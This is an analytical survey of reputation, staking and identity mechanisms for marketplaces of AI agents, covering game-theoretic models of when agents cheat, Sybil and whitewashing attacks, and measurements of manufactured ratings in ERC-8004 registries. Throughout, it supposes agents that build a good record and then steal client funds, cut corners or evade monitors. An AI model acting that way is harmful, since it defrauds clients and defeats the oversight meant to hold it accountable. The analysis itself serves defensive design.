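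Appeals help agents that the marketplace has wrongly rejected or removed. The reviewer needs new evidence, such as another set of trial jobs, because repeating the calculation would give the same answer. Small operators may not appeal, even when they are right, if they have to pay for the review, but if the marketplace pays, it will attract hopeless appeals. Charging a fee and refunding it if the appeal succeeds is a reasonable compromise.

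### Reputation-gated access as a safety measure

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes access rules to address the risk that many limited agents could combine their skills and reach general intelligence without anyone noticing. It recommends confining agents to controlled markets with several layers of protection, including reputation-gated access. It doesn't give a formula for the score or specify the minimum needed for access.

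Each agent also registers a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software allows only the actions and data that the role requires. Before taking on a high-consequence task, the agent deposits a bond, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer confirms that it acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that breaches trust loses access quickly, and the market may also cancel its identity credentials and freeze its deposits.

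Fast removal makes sense when an agent could do a lot of damage before a human steps in. It also makes false alarms more harmful, so the market needs a fast way to reinstate agents removed by mistake. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for procedures to resume an agent's activity when an interruption proves unjustified.

*Distributional AGI Safety* points out that safety checks use computing time and slow agents down, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. A score that rewards speed would make this worse. The paper suggests safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but acknowledges that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. These proposals have not yet been tested in experiments.

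### AgentCity's low floor and sliding pay

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents with different owners vote on how to divide up shared work, software enforces the result, and humans settle disputes. Reputation affects who gets the work, but each agent has one vote whatever its score.

Reputation runs from 0 to 1,000. Newcomers deposit a stake and start at 500, and the default minimum for staying in the market is 100. This minimum excludes very few agents because reputation is a moving average of performance. An agent whose work consistently scored 20 percent would settle at about 200 and remain in the market.

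The main incentive is pay. An agent at 500 gets the normal reward for a job, an agent at 0 gets 25 percent less, and an agent at 1,000 gets 25 percent more. Every ten points are worth half a percent of the normal reward across the whole scale, so a higher score always earns more. The bonuses come from a common treasury, which also pays for insurance and other costs. Ruan and Zhang estimate that with the default settings the treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so someone would have to adjust the fees or the bonuses.

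Reputation also affects who wins a job. With reputation on a scale of 0 to 1, each bid scores

0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

This rule puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Suppose the budget is $100 and both agents have the right skills. If a veteran with a reputation of 0.9 asks for $90, a newcomer at 0.5 has to ask for less than $30 to win. If the veteran asks for less than $60, the newcomer can't win even by working for free.

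AgentCity limits concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the agents' market shares. Ruan and Zhang calculate that their default limit stops any agent from taking more than about 63 percent of the work when there are at least 15 competitors. This maximum share hardly changes as more agents join, so in a market with a thousand competitors, one agent could still have about 63 percent of the work and leave the others to share the remaining 37 percent.

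Automatic monitoring can freeze a task if an agent behaves unusually. After a false alarm, a panel of at least five human adjudicators can unfreeze the task, so reversing a freeze takes more time and effort than imposing one.

Ruan and Zhang have run only small pilots, with five agents and mock contracts. Their main experiment, with 200 agents, was still under way when they published. They will add prompts, enforceable contracts and economic incentives in stages, and halfway through they will remove 20 agents with high reputations to see whether the economy recovers. But they will add the floor, the pay scale and the other incentives in the same stage, so even a good result would not show which of them worked.

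### AgentValve's payment limits

When a single score controls access, a client might trust an agent with any amount once its score is high enough. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces that score with limits on how much each participant will risk on another.

Suppose a client will risk up to $50 on A, and A will risk up to $20 on C. The client has never used C but can pay it up to $20 through this chain of trust. The money goes straight to C, while the software reserves $20 of each limit so no other payment can use it.

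If the client is satisfied, both limits return to normal and the client gains a direct limit of $20 with C. It can now pay C up to $40, half directly and half through A. If the client complains, the reserved amounts are permanently lost. The client's limit with A falls to $30 and A's limit with C falls to zero, so A loses some of the client's trust for recommending C. A neutral report restores the old limits but gives the client no direct limit with C.

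An attacker can create thousands of identities that trust one another without limit, but honest clients' money can reach those identities only within the limits that honest participants have granted them. At any moment, honest participants can have no more than the total of those limits at risk with the attacker.

A new service provider joins by paying a non-refundable fee, say $20, and gets a $20 limit from a participant that the designers trusted at the start. A swindler would have to spend $20 to put $20 of other people's money at risk. An honest newcomer recovers the fee gradually, which would take $80 of sales at a 25 percent profit margin.

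Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on artificial networks and on a network of 1,055 participants taken from Ethereum transactions in 2026. With 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the original limit. Under two simpler rules, which counted positive ratings or added up transaction values, it grew 10,000-fold. The researchers set up the simpler rules so that each fake identity would add the same amount, which makes the comparison less impressive.

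On the Ethereum network, AgentValve approved only 50 of 100 sampled payments even with the most generous settings. Of the 50 it refused, 44 would have failed under any settings because the participants had not granted enough trust. On a large artificial network with more connections, it approved all of the payments. AgentValve might refuse fewer payments in a real market than the Ethereum test suggests, since 87 percent of the transfers in the data were between parties that had dealt with each other before, and satisfied clients no longer need a chain of trust.

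Longer chains let more payments through but also let dishonest buyers do more damage. A buyer can pay through several honest agents and then complain falsely, which destroys some trust at every link. For each dollar the buyer has paid to honest agents, AgentValve caps the damage at $1 if chains have at most two links, or $9 if they have up to ten. On the Ethereum network, two links were enough for only 13 of the 100 payments.

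Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, not total losses over time. If a client does not report a problem before the deadline, AgentValve treats the result as neutral and restores the old limits. Invoice clients may take months to discover that they paid for goods that never arrived. By then, the agent responsible could have used the same $20 limit many times.

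## When does a reputation make honesty pay?

AgentValve limits how much an agent can steal at any one time. A reputation instead deters theft by putting the agent's future business at risk, which works only if that business is worth more than what the agent could steal.

### What cheating has to cost

Suppose an agent handles $10,000 of clients' payments in each period and keeps 10 percent as its fee, but could steal all of it. Its operator counts a dollar next period as worth 95 cents today, because it could earn a return on the money in the meantime. If the agent stays honest for ever, its fees are worth

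1,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.95² × 1,000 + … = 1,000 / (1 − 0.95) = $20,000

which is twice the volume it handles.

Stealing brings in $10,000 at once. If the theft ended the agent's career, honesty would pay twice as well. But suppose the agent can come back after *T* idle periods and pick up all its old business. Honesty then pays only if

10,000 + 0.95^(*T* + 1) × 20,000 ≤ 20,000

so *T* must be at least 13. After a ban of 12 periods, the thief would still come out about $270 ahead.

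The fee matters as much as the ban. If competition pushed the fee down to 5 percent, honesty would be worth only $10,000, the same as the theft, and only permanent exclusion would deter cheating. At 4 percent, even permanent exclusion would not be enough. Deterrence also weakens if the marketplace might close. With a 10 percent fee and a 5 percent chance of permanent closure each period, the ban would have to last 35 periods.

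A stake directly reduces the gain from cheating. If the operator forfeits a $5,000 deposit when its agent steals, the agent gains only $5,000, and five idle periods are enough to deter theft, ignoring the cost of tying up the deposit. If the agent could resume all its business immediately, the stake would have to be $9,000, the stolen money minus the fee the agent gave up.

These figures assume that somebody always catches the thief. If clients catch only some thefts, and being caught once ends the agent's career, honesty pays only when the chance of detection is at least 47 percent. The $5,000 stake lowers this to 38 percent. *AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in generative AI markets, uses a similar calculation and cautiously assumes that an undetected cheat loses no reputation. It shows that the more future income a cheat stands to lose, the smaller the stake can be.

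Small-scale cheating is easier to deter. If agent B saves $500 a period by skipping the delivery notes, a 2.6 percent chance of losing all its future income is enough to make skipping unprofitable. Auditing 2 percent of batches could create that risk. If B handles ten batches a period and skips the notes for all of them, the auditor has an 18 percent chance of picking at least one.

Future clients also have to hear about the cheating. Hu and colleagues cite a result from evolutionary biology that cooperation among strangers can last only if the chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. For example, if careful work costs an agent $1 and is worth $4 to the client, that chance must be above one in four.

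### Why a better record can increase the temptation

The agent's volume is fixed in the example, but in the model that Gatta and colleagues propose, it depends on the agent's reputation score and the score's depth, meaning how much recent evidence supports it. Both range from 0 to 1, and an agent needs both to attract work. In their numerical examples, volume as a share of the maximum is the square root of the product of score and depth. An agent with a score of 0.9 therefore handles 30% of the maximum volume if its depth is 0.1, and 90% if its depth is 0.9.

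In each period the agent either continues honestly or cashes out. If it continues, it earns its fee and chooses how much effort to spend on quality, which raises its later scores. If it cashes out, it takes part of the money in its care, forfeits any stake, pays a restart cost and begins again with almost no record.

A better reputation therefore raises both the value of staying honest and the amount the agent can steal. When reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if

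share the agent can steal > fee / (1 − discount factor)

In the baseline, the agent can steal 70 percent of its volume, the fee is 6 percent, a restart costs 0.05 and the new identity handles only 0.01 of the maximum volume. With a discount factor of 0.9, honesty is worth 0.6 times the volume, and cheating is worth 0.7 times the volume minus about 0.045. The table applies this calculation to three agents with the same score.

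| Score | Depth | Volume | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.180 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.360 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.585 |

The agent with the thinnest record stays honest and the other two cheat. The threshold between honesty and cheating is a volume of about 0.45. The agents with long, excellent records have the most reason to steal, so a client can't treat such a record as a guarantee.

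A more patient operator reverses this. With a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2 times the volume, so cheating never pays, and a better reputation makes it even less attractive. The reversal happens at a discount factor of about 0.91. If restarting were free at 0.95, agents with a volume below about 0.27 would steal under one new identity after another, while larger agents would stay honest.

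These calculations hold reputation fixed, so a restarted agent's reputation never grows. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer. When each update moved reputation only 0.1 percent of the way towards the latest result, the dividing line almost matched the simple formula. The match got worse as they raised the rate towards 20 percent, and a better reputation then increased temptation in some parts of the range and reduced it in others.

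They also measured the share of all combinations of score and depth at which cheating pays. Patience, larger stakes and forcing a cheat to start again under a new identity generally reduced it. An agent that keeps its name also keeps most of its record, so a forced restart can deter cheating even though new identities usually help cheats. Suppose the score is a moving average that gives the latest result a weight of 10 percent, and depth changes at the same rate. An agent with a score and depth of 0.9 that steals everything it can and keeps its name would lose only about 5 percent of its volume. A marketplace that proves a theft should therefore cancel the whole record instead of adding one bad rating to it.

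The measure counts combinations of score and record depth rather than agents, so even a small region of cheating could contain many real agents if most had high scores and deep records. The model also assumes that ratings are accurate and honest, and Gatta and colleagues have not yet tested it on data from real markets.

### What a stake costs honest agents

An operator can't use staked money for anything else. The next table adds the cost of holding a $5,000 stake to the earlier example of the agent that handles $10,000 a period.

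| Stake and holding cost per period | Value of honesty | Lead over cheating if the cheat never returns | Idle periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | $20,000 | $10,000 | 13 |
| $5,000 at no cost | $20,000 | $15,000 | 5 |
| $5,000 at 3% | $17,000 | $12,000 | 6 |
| $5,000 at 5% | $15,000 | $10,000 | 7 |
| $5,000 at 7% | $13,000 | $8,000 | 9 |
| $5,000 at 10% | $10,000 | $5,000 | 13 |

At a holding cost of 5 percent, the stake doesn't change how much more honesty pays than cheating. Gatta and colleagues show that, in general, this switching point comes when the holding cost equals one minus the discount factor, because holding the stake for ever then costs as much as losing it once. Above that point, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting to an agent with plenty of business.

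A smaller lead does not necessarily mean that more agents will cheat. When holding the stake costs 7 percent, the lead shrinks to $8,000, but a ban of nine periods is enough to deter cheating, compared with 13 without a stake. The ban can be shorter because a cheat that returns must also hold a stake, which makes returning less valuable. Gatta and colleagues prove that, when reputations barely change, a larger stake never makes cheating pay where it otherwise wouldn't, as long as the cost rate for holding the stake is below the fee rate. In the example, the two rates are equal at 10 percent, and the stake does nothing to deter cheating. At 12 percent, it would make cheating harder to deter, and the ban would have to last 19 periods.

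The operator in the example discounts the future because it could invest its money elsewhere. At the switching point, an idle stake would therefore cost it about 5 percent a period. A marketplace can lower this cost by paying interest on stakes or accepting assets that have few other uses.

A marketplace can also ask for a smaller stake if operators value their future income. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, with a holding cost of 3 percent, a stake of 61 percent of volume would deter even an operator that ignores the future. A stake of about 8 percent is enough for an operator with a discount factor of 0.9, because it also has future income to lose. But at a discount factor of 0.85 the required stake is about 32 percent, and a marketplace can't easily tell how patient an operator is.

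A larger stake also reduces effort among agents that never cheat, because the cost of holding it makes extra business less profitable. These agents also try less hard as their score rises, because they have less left to gain. They try harder when the record behind the score is deeper, because a good score then brings in more work. An agent with a near-perfect score from a few early jobs therefore has the least reason to try hard.

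A threat to take the stake has to be believable, but a platform that earns commission from a popular agent may prefer to overlook its misconduct. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) argues that smart contracts remove this problem, because the software takes the stake automatically after a recorded failure. Somebody still has to record the failure correctly. The framework also keeps the stake locked for at least one period after the operator asks to withdraw it. The lock would have to last for months to cover invoice fraud that clients take months to discover.

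Designers disagree about whether a good reputation should reduce the penalty. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, sometimes fines human auditors who vote against the majority, and the chance of a fine falls as an auditor's reputation rises. If that chance ranged from 10 to 50 percent, an auditor with a reputation of 0.9 would pay a fine for 14 percent of such votes and one with 0.2 for 42 percent. This rule is lenient towards careful people who make occasional mistakes. For an agent that handles money, it would weaken the penalty as the agent's reputation rose, and with it the amount the agent could steal.

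*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) addresses another weakness. If each fine is a fixed share of the remaining stake, an operator's fines shrink as it loses money. A 20 percent fine on $5,000 is $1,000, and the next is $800. The paper's rule raises the rate after suspicious audit results so that repeat offenders don't pay smaller fines.

### How a small doubt can keep sellers honest

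The deterrence condition assumes that the agent's business has no known end. If everyone knows which job will be the last, the agent has no reason to be honest on that job, so the client won't hire the agent for it. The agent then has nothing to lose by cheating on the job before, and the same argument applies to every earlier job.

The economist Reinhard Selten found this problem in a game about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war would deter later competitors, but it costs the store money. In the last town there are no later competitors to deter, so the store doesn't start a price war. That means a price war in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never starts one.

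*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small doubt changes the outcome. If competitors think there is some chance that the store enjoys price wars, even a store that doesn't has a reason to fight early on, because giving way once would reveal that it doesn't. Suppose a competitor gains as much from entering unopposed as it loses in a price war. Even if the chance that the store enjoys fighting is only one in a thousand, nobody enters while more than ten towns remain. Halving the chance raises that threshold by only about one town.

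In Tadelis's two-month example, a buyer needs at least a 60 percent chance that the seller is honest to risk a single purchase. With two months to go, a 36 percent chance is enough, because an opportunistic seller will sometimes ship in the first month to look honest. With ten months to go, 0.6 percent is enough if the seller is patient. Clients can therefore risk hiring an operator even if they think only a few operators would be honest without a reputation to protect, as long as operators are patient and expect a long series of jobs.

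*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar result by assuming that competitors suspect the store may follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. It finds that a firm will sacrifice more for a reputation if it can use that reputation more often and cares more about the future. An agent that processes invoices every day has much more to gain from a good reputation than one that an operator sets up for a single project.

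Kreps and Wilson also considered the case where both sides have a reputation to protect. Each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, and both lose money in the meantime. Two agents could end up in the same position if one was building a reputation for disputing every bill and the other for never giving refunds.

If the series of jobs has no end, many outcomes are possible, including one in which nobody trusts anybody. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a sufficiently patient player can avoid the bad outcomes if others believe there is even a small chance that it always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to. It can then earn almost as much as if it could make a binding commitment.

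The result weakens if observers can't tell different strategies apart. This matters for hiring because a client who never hires an agent never learns whether it would have been honest, so patience alone does not solve the cold start problem. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) also points out that a player whose actions can end the game early may be unable to build a reputation at all. A marketplace that removes agents after one or two early failures creates that risk.

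### Why reputations wear out

*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) lists a model by the economist Bengt Holmström among those in which reputation leads to better work. In the model, employers see a worker's results but cannot separate talent from effort, so a new worker tries hard to look talented. As the worker's record grows, each new result changes the employers' opinion less. The worker then has less reason to try hard, and effort can fade once employers know how able the worker is.

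Scores can have the same effect, since under the beta rule one more result barely moves the score of an agent with a long record. In Gatta and colleagues' model, effort instead rises with depth because the scoring rule is different. The latest result always has the same weight, however long the record is, and a deeper record makes each point of score bring in more work. Forgetting old results therefore helps maintain effort as well as reveal changes in quality.

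How much a reputation encourages honesty also depends on what kind of event changes clients' minds. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, found that the incentive to invest in quality falls as reputation rises when buyers learn mainly from good news, and increases with reputation when they learn mainly from bad news. If clients notice only exceptional savings, an agent they already think exceptional has little to gain. If they notice only privacy breaches, a trusted agent has the most to lose, but a distrusted one may stop trying to prevent them.

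Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that some reputations cannot last. In their model, customers see only noisy signs of what a seller does. If a seller would prefer to cut corners whenever it had no reputation to protect, customers will almost surely learn this eventually.

Suppose an honest agent gets a bad report on 5 percent of jobs and one that cuts corners gets them on 10 percent. If a client is 99.9 percent sure that an agent is honest, one bad report lowers that confidence only to 99.8 percent, so cutting corners once barely hurts the agent's reputation. But an agent that reasons this way will do it repeatedly, and clients will eventually be able to tell from the reports.

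This is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's result, because a patient seller can earn a great deal from its reputation before losing it, and early income counts most when it adds up its earnings from the start. Clients who arrive late get worse service. The decline also depends on clients having an imperfect view of what the agent does. If they could see exactly what it did, one lapse would expose it, and a reputation could last for ever. Checks that show whether an agent opened the delivery note are therefore more useful than extra star ratings.

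Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need some continuing source of uncertainty, such as abilities that change over time. If clients know that an agent may have changed, they keep looking at its latest work.

### When honest agents avoid the right answer

Wanting a good reputation can also make honest experts useless. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), dishonest mechanics replace every engine, so an honest mechanic may refuse to replace an engine that needs it, for fear of looking dishonest.

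An invoice agent could face the same problem. Suppose 5 percent of agents flag every invoice because they charge for each review. Honest agents flag only invoices that look wrong, which in a difficult category is half of them. A client stops using an agent once the chance that it is dishonest passes 25 percent. That chance is 17 percent after two flags in a row and 30 percent after three. An honest agent that has just flagged two invoices will therefore approve the third to keep the client, even if the invoice is fraudulent.

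The client can work out that after a second flag, the agent will not flag fraud again. Such an agent is of no use, so the client drops it. To avoid being dropped, an honest agent does not raise the second flag, and by the same reasoning it does not raise the first. Honest agents therefore flag nothing, and nobody hires them.

Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid this loss if all of them have long-run objectives. A client that expects to use an agent for years can put up with several flags to find out whether they are justified, while a client with only one job has no reason to. A marketplace could find this out for clients by auditing flagged invoices and publishing how many were wrong. It could also shorten the record that clients see. If they saw only the last two jobs, their suspicion would never rise above 17 percent, and the agent could flag any invoice it thought was wrong.

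### The last job and the big job

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) reports that eBay sellers collect more negative ratings just before they quit, when they have little future business left to lose. It also found that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5 percent into a decline of 8 percent, and that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave.

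The bad ratings before exit are what one would expect if sellers stopped trying once they had decided to go. But a run of bad luck could also drive a seller out, since bad ratings reduce sales. The figures support the theory without showing how many sellers planned to cheat at the end. (Experiments with language models can look for such plans more directly, and a later section covers them.)

Letting an operator sell its reputation can restore the incentive to be honest. In the model in Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), each owner of a business name trades for only one period. An owner earns 1 by serving the customer honestly and 2 by cheating, but can sell the name afterwards only if no owner has ever cheated under it. If the name sells for more than 1, an owner earns more by being honest, even though they are about to retire. The drawback for agent markets is that a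 swindler may also find the name worth buying if it gives access to enough money.

An agent can also plan from the start to build a good reputation and then steal. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that internet sellers could build a reputation quickly in order to exploit it. Growth gives such a seller a good reason to wait. Suppose the agent that handles $10,000 a period charges only 4 percent, so little that even permanent exclusion would not deter it from stealing. If its volume is growing by more than about 1 percent a period, it still does better to work honestly for one more period and steal the larger amount. It steals when growth slows, and by then its record is at its longest.

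The cheat can also build its record on small jobs and then steal from a large one. If an agent completes 100 jobs worth $10 each and then steals $5,000, the beta rule lowers its score only from 0.99 to 0.98. Weighting each job by its value would lower the score to 0.17, but the money would already be gone. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested similar attacks on published reputation systems and found that cheats could profit just by choosing a good sequence of honest and dishonest sales.

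A better defence is to compare the value of each new job with what the agent would lose by stealing. With a 10 percent fee, the agent that normally handles $10,000 a period has enough future business to keep it honest until it receives an extra job worth more than about $11,000. Above that amount, it does better to steal everything it holds, even if it can never work again. For an extra job worth $50,000, the client should ask for a stake of at least $35,000, however good the agent's score is.

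## What happens when identities and ratings are cheap?

Bans, bad scores and records of theft are attached to a name, so an operator who can register another name for free can escape them. Researchers call this whitewashing.

An agent's incentive to restart under a new name depends on the score a market gives newcomers. The beta rule starts every agent at 0.50, so an agent gains from a new name once its score falls below that. AI-Work starts newcomers at the average for their type of job, which would give every below-average agent a reason to restart. Clients would soon notice that many "new" agents were old ones under new names and would start avoiding newcomers, including agent C, which really is new. To remove the incentive entirely, a market would have to start newcomers at its lowest score.

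### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Hu and colleagues base part of their case against agent reputations on three theorems about cheap identities. The first, from Friedman and Resnick (2001), shows that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free. In their model, players are repeatedly paired at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see each name's record. In every round, some players leave and others replace them. Players can change names freely, and a few behave badly whatever the incentives.

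No stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation than one in which established players cooperate with one another but take advantage of newcomers, who must accept this before they gain the same standing. Threatening to distrust all newcomers after a single offence would deter everyone except the few players who always misbehave. One of them would soon offend, and carrying out the threat would ruin the market.

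Treating newcomers badly works like charging them dues, and the dues have to be large. In the last section's example, an agent handles $10,000 a period for a 10 percent fee, and an honest career is worth $20,000. If a thief can return in the next period under a new name, the dues must be about $9,500 to deter the theft. Honest newcomers have to pay them too, and lose nearly half the value of their careers. If competition pushed the fee down to 5 percent, the necessary dues would equal the full value of an honest career. At any lower fee, no level of dues would both deter thieves and attract honest newcomers.

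The cold start problem is therefore partly a defence against operators who discard one identity for another. If a marketplace gives newcomers a generous score or guaranteed work, it helps C, but B's operator also loses less by abandoning B and starting again under a new identity.

### One operator posing as many

An operator can also keep its name and create others. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that appear to be independent, for example to praise its own agent or complain about a rival's.

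Douceur (2002) asked whether participants could detect one attacker posing as many. In his model, they know one another only through the messages they exchange, and no central authority vouches for anyone. They can at most set a test that uses up some resource, such as a computing puzzle. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests don't happen simultaneously, it can pass as any number, because it can reuse the same machines. Letting members vouch for newcomers has a similar weakness. If three members can admit a newcomer, an attacker with three identities inside can admit as many more as it likes.

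Stopping one operator from posing as many agents requires either an authority that checks identities or tests that everyone takes at the same time with similar resources. The second can't work for AI agents, because a puzzle that a small firm can solve is no obstacle to a company with a data centre. A marketplace's owner can act as the authority, but an open registry has nobody in that role.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed that a scoring rule can't make fake identities useless if it treats all identities alike, so that a score depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on whose they are. The only exceptions are trivial rules, such as giving everybody the same score. Suppose B's operator registers copies of A, B and C and makes them rate one another exactly as the originals do. A and its copy have the same pattern of ratings, so the rule must give them the same score, and the operator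 now owns an agent with A's reputation.

Some rules that measure trust from a chosen starting point do resist the attack. One limits how much trust each link can carry and defines an agent's score as the most trust that can flow to it from a trusted participant. The payment limits that Zhang and colleagues designed for AgentValve use the same principle.

A reputation system with a trusted starting point can still be manipulated. EigenTrust has one, yet B and C could overtake the trusted agent A by passing A's support back and forth. Even a rule based on flows can be manipulated. Suppose the attacker scores 40 and agent D scores 50, of which 30 reaches D through the attacker. The attacker can withdraw its support, which cuts D to 20 and moves the attacker above it. Cheng and Friedman showed that counting only the strongest single chain of trust prevents this, because any agent that depends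 on the attacker then already ranks no higher than the attacker. Such a rule ignores a lot of evidence, and somebody still has to choose whom to trust at the start.

### How ERC-8004 stores ratings

ERC-8004 deliberately has no such starting point. The standard provides three registries on each blockchain. The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as running a job again. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on the main networks by May 2026.

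A rating records the agent, the rater's address, a number and two optional labels for what the number measures. It can also link to a file with more detail, such as a proof of payment. The rater can later revoke the rating, which marks it without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply. The software bars only an agent's owner and the owner's authorised operators from rating it. But an address is an account that anyone can create by generating a cryptographic key, so an owner can praise its own agent from another address.

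Earlier versions were stricter. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed that an agent should authorise each client before the client could rate it. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but noted that authorisation "only partially mitigates spam". The live software has neither restriction. Authorisation would have done little to prevent self-praise, since an operator could authorise its own fake clients. It would have stopped strangers from sabotaging an agent with bad ratings, but it would also have let the agent turn away clients who seemed likely to complain.

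The standard leaves scoring to others because De Rossi and colleagues wanted to allow sophisticated scoring methods and competing services, including auditors and insurers. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* describes how a client might, for example, trust a known monitoring company to report whether agents respond, and ignore everyone else's reports on that point. CryptoSlate notes that even for the simple average the standard provides, the client has to list the raters to include, so it must already know which raters to trust.

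The identity token is also transferable, and the record goes with it, so an operator that needs a good record can try to buy one. RNWY's *Agent8*, a page about one agent on Base, lists about 1,200 reviews and six changes of ownership.

### The first months of ratings

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the registries to 13 May 2026.

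| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
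| Raters flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The ratings use mixed scales, and some of the numbers are not scores at all. On Base, all 957 ratings labelled "miner-vouch" are 1 and all 2,946 labelled "trade" are 0. A client who read these as scores out of 100 would think the agents were terrible.

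Hardly any ratings come with evidence that the rater had used the agent. For example, two ratings that appear in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) and another Quicknode record don't describe any job. They were given a day apart to different agents on different blockchains, but both award 100 for privacy and give the same reason: "Audited implementations of ERC-8004 lead to higher confidence in deployments."

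Some raters might not have bothered to attach evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. On Base, only 6.2 percent of raters had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that x402 uses. Because this test counts payments to anyone, it can include raters who never paid the agent they rated. But it would miss clients who paid by card or ordinary transfer, or who used a free service, so the other 93.8 percent need not all be fake.

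A comparison across blockchains also suggests that the ratings are a poor measure of quality. If they measured it well, agents with high ratings on one blockchain should tend to have high ratings on another. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were not significantly correlated. Nearly all of these agents averaged between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The narrow range on BNB Smart Chain makes a correlation harder to detect, and the raters may have judged different things, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

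A single perfect rating lifts the median agent's score past 90 and costs only the network fee, as does a rating that ruins an agent's score. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that the fee was $0.0027 and that the median agent had received 259 times as much in payments. That was only 70 cents, so in most cases there was very little to steal. The median covers only agents whose payments the researchers could trace, and it measures past income, not what an attacker could gain.

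### What a shared funder proves

The most striking figures in the table are the shares of coordinated raters. A new address needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced where each rater's first money came from. They flagged raters who shared a source as a possible coordinated group.

Some groups of raters are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator paid for 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. On Ethereum, nine raters with the same funder gave three agents 90 ratings in total, and 89 percent of those ratings were 100.

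The largest group on BNB Smart Chain is more ambiguous. Its 20 raters wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73 percent of their scores were 70. An operator trying to inflate its agents' scores would probably choose a higher number. A company that tests agents automatically from several addresses could produce the same pattern, and SATI encourages companies to run such tests.

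A shared funding source can also link people who have no other connection. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from the same few exchanges. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary addresses, which this would not remove. A marketplace might also fund addresses for its genuine clients. Platforms already hand out identities in this way. An address associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses.

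The method can also miss attackers. Those who know about it can fund each address from a different source, and excluding smart contracts could have hidden the 80 addresses on Base. The share of fake raters could therefore be higher or lower than the flagged share.

Even when one party controls a group, the group's purpose may be unclear. Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings and recalculated the scores of agents that still had others. The median effect of the flagged ratings had been an increase of 11 points on Ethereum, a decrease of nine points on BNB Smart Chain and almost no change on Base. The group might belong to the agent's owner, a competitor, or someone generating activity in the hope of a reward. RNWY cautions that an agent with suspicious ratings may be the beneficiary, the victim or uninvolved.

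*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all registered within eight hours on the launch day. One address wrote 645 of the agents' 980 ratings. Liu marks such raters for further study and states that the marks do not establish malice.

How much harm the ratings did is also unknown. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether clients chose worse agents or lost money because of the ratings, and clients who never looked at them can't have been misled. There is strong evidence that a client should not rely on a plain average of these ratings, much weaker evidence on how many raters were dishonest, and no evidence on losses.

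### Later counts

The registry kept growing, but about 95 percent of agents on Ethereum had no raters as of 9 June 2026, according to OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* Only 35 agents had more than four.

TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* reports 374,082 ratings on Base by 28 July, three times the number in May. One agent received 280,882 of them from 62 addresses. Of the 11,040 raters, 90 percent had rated only one agent. They could be disposable addresses or clients who had only one agent to rate.

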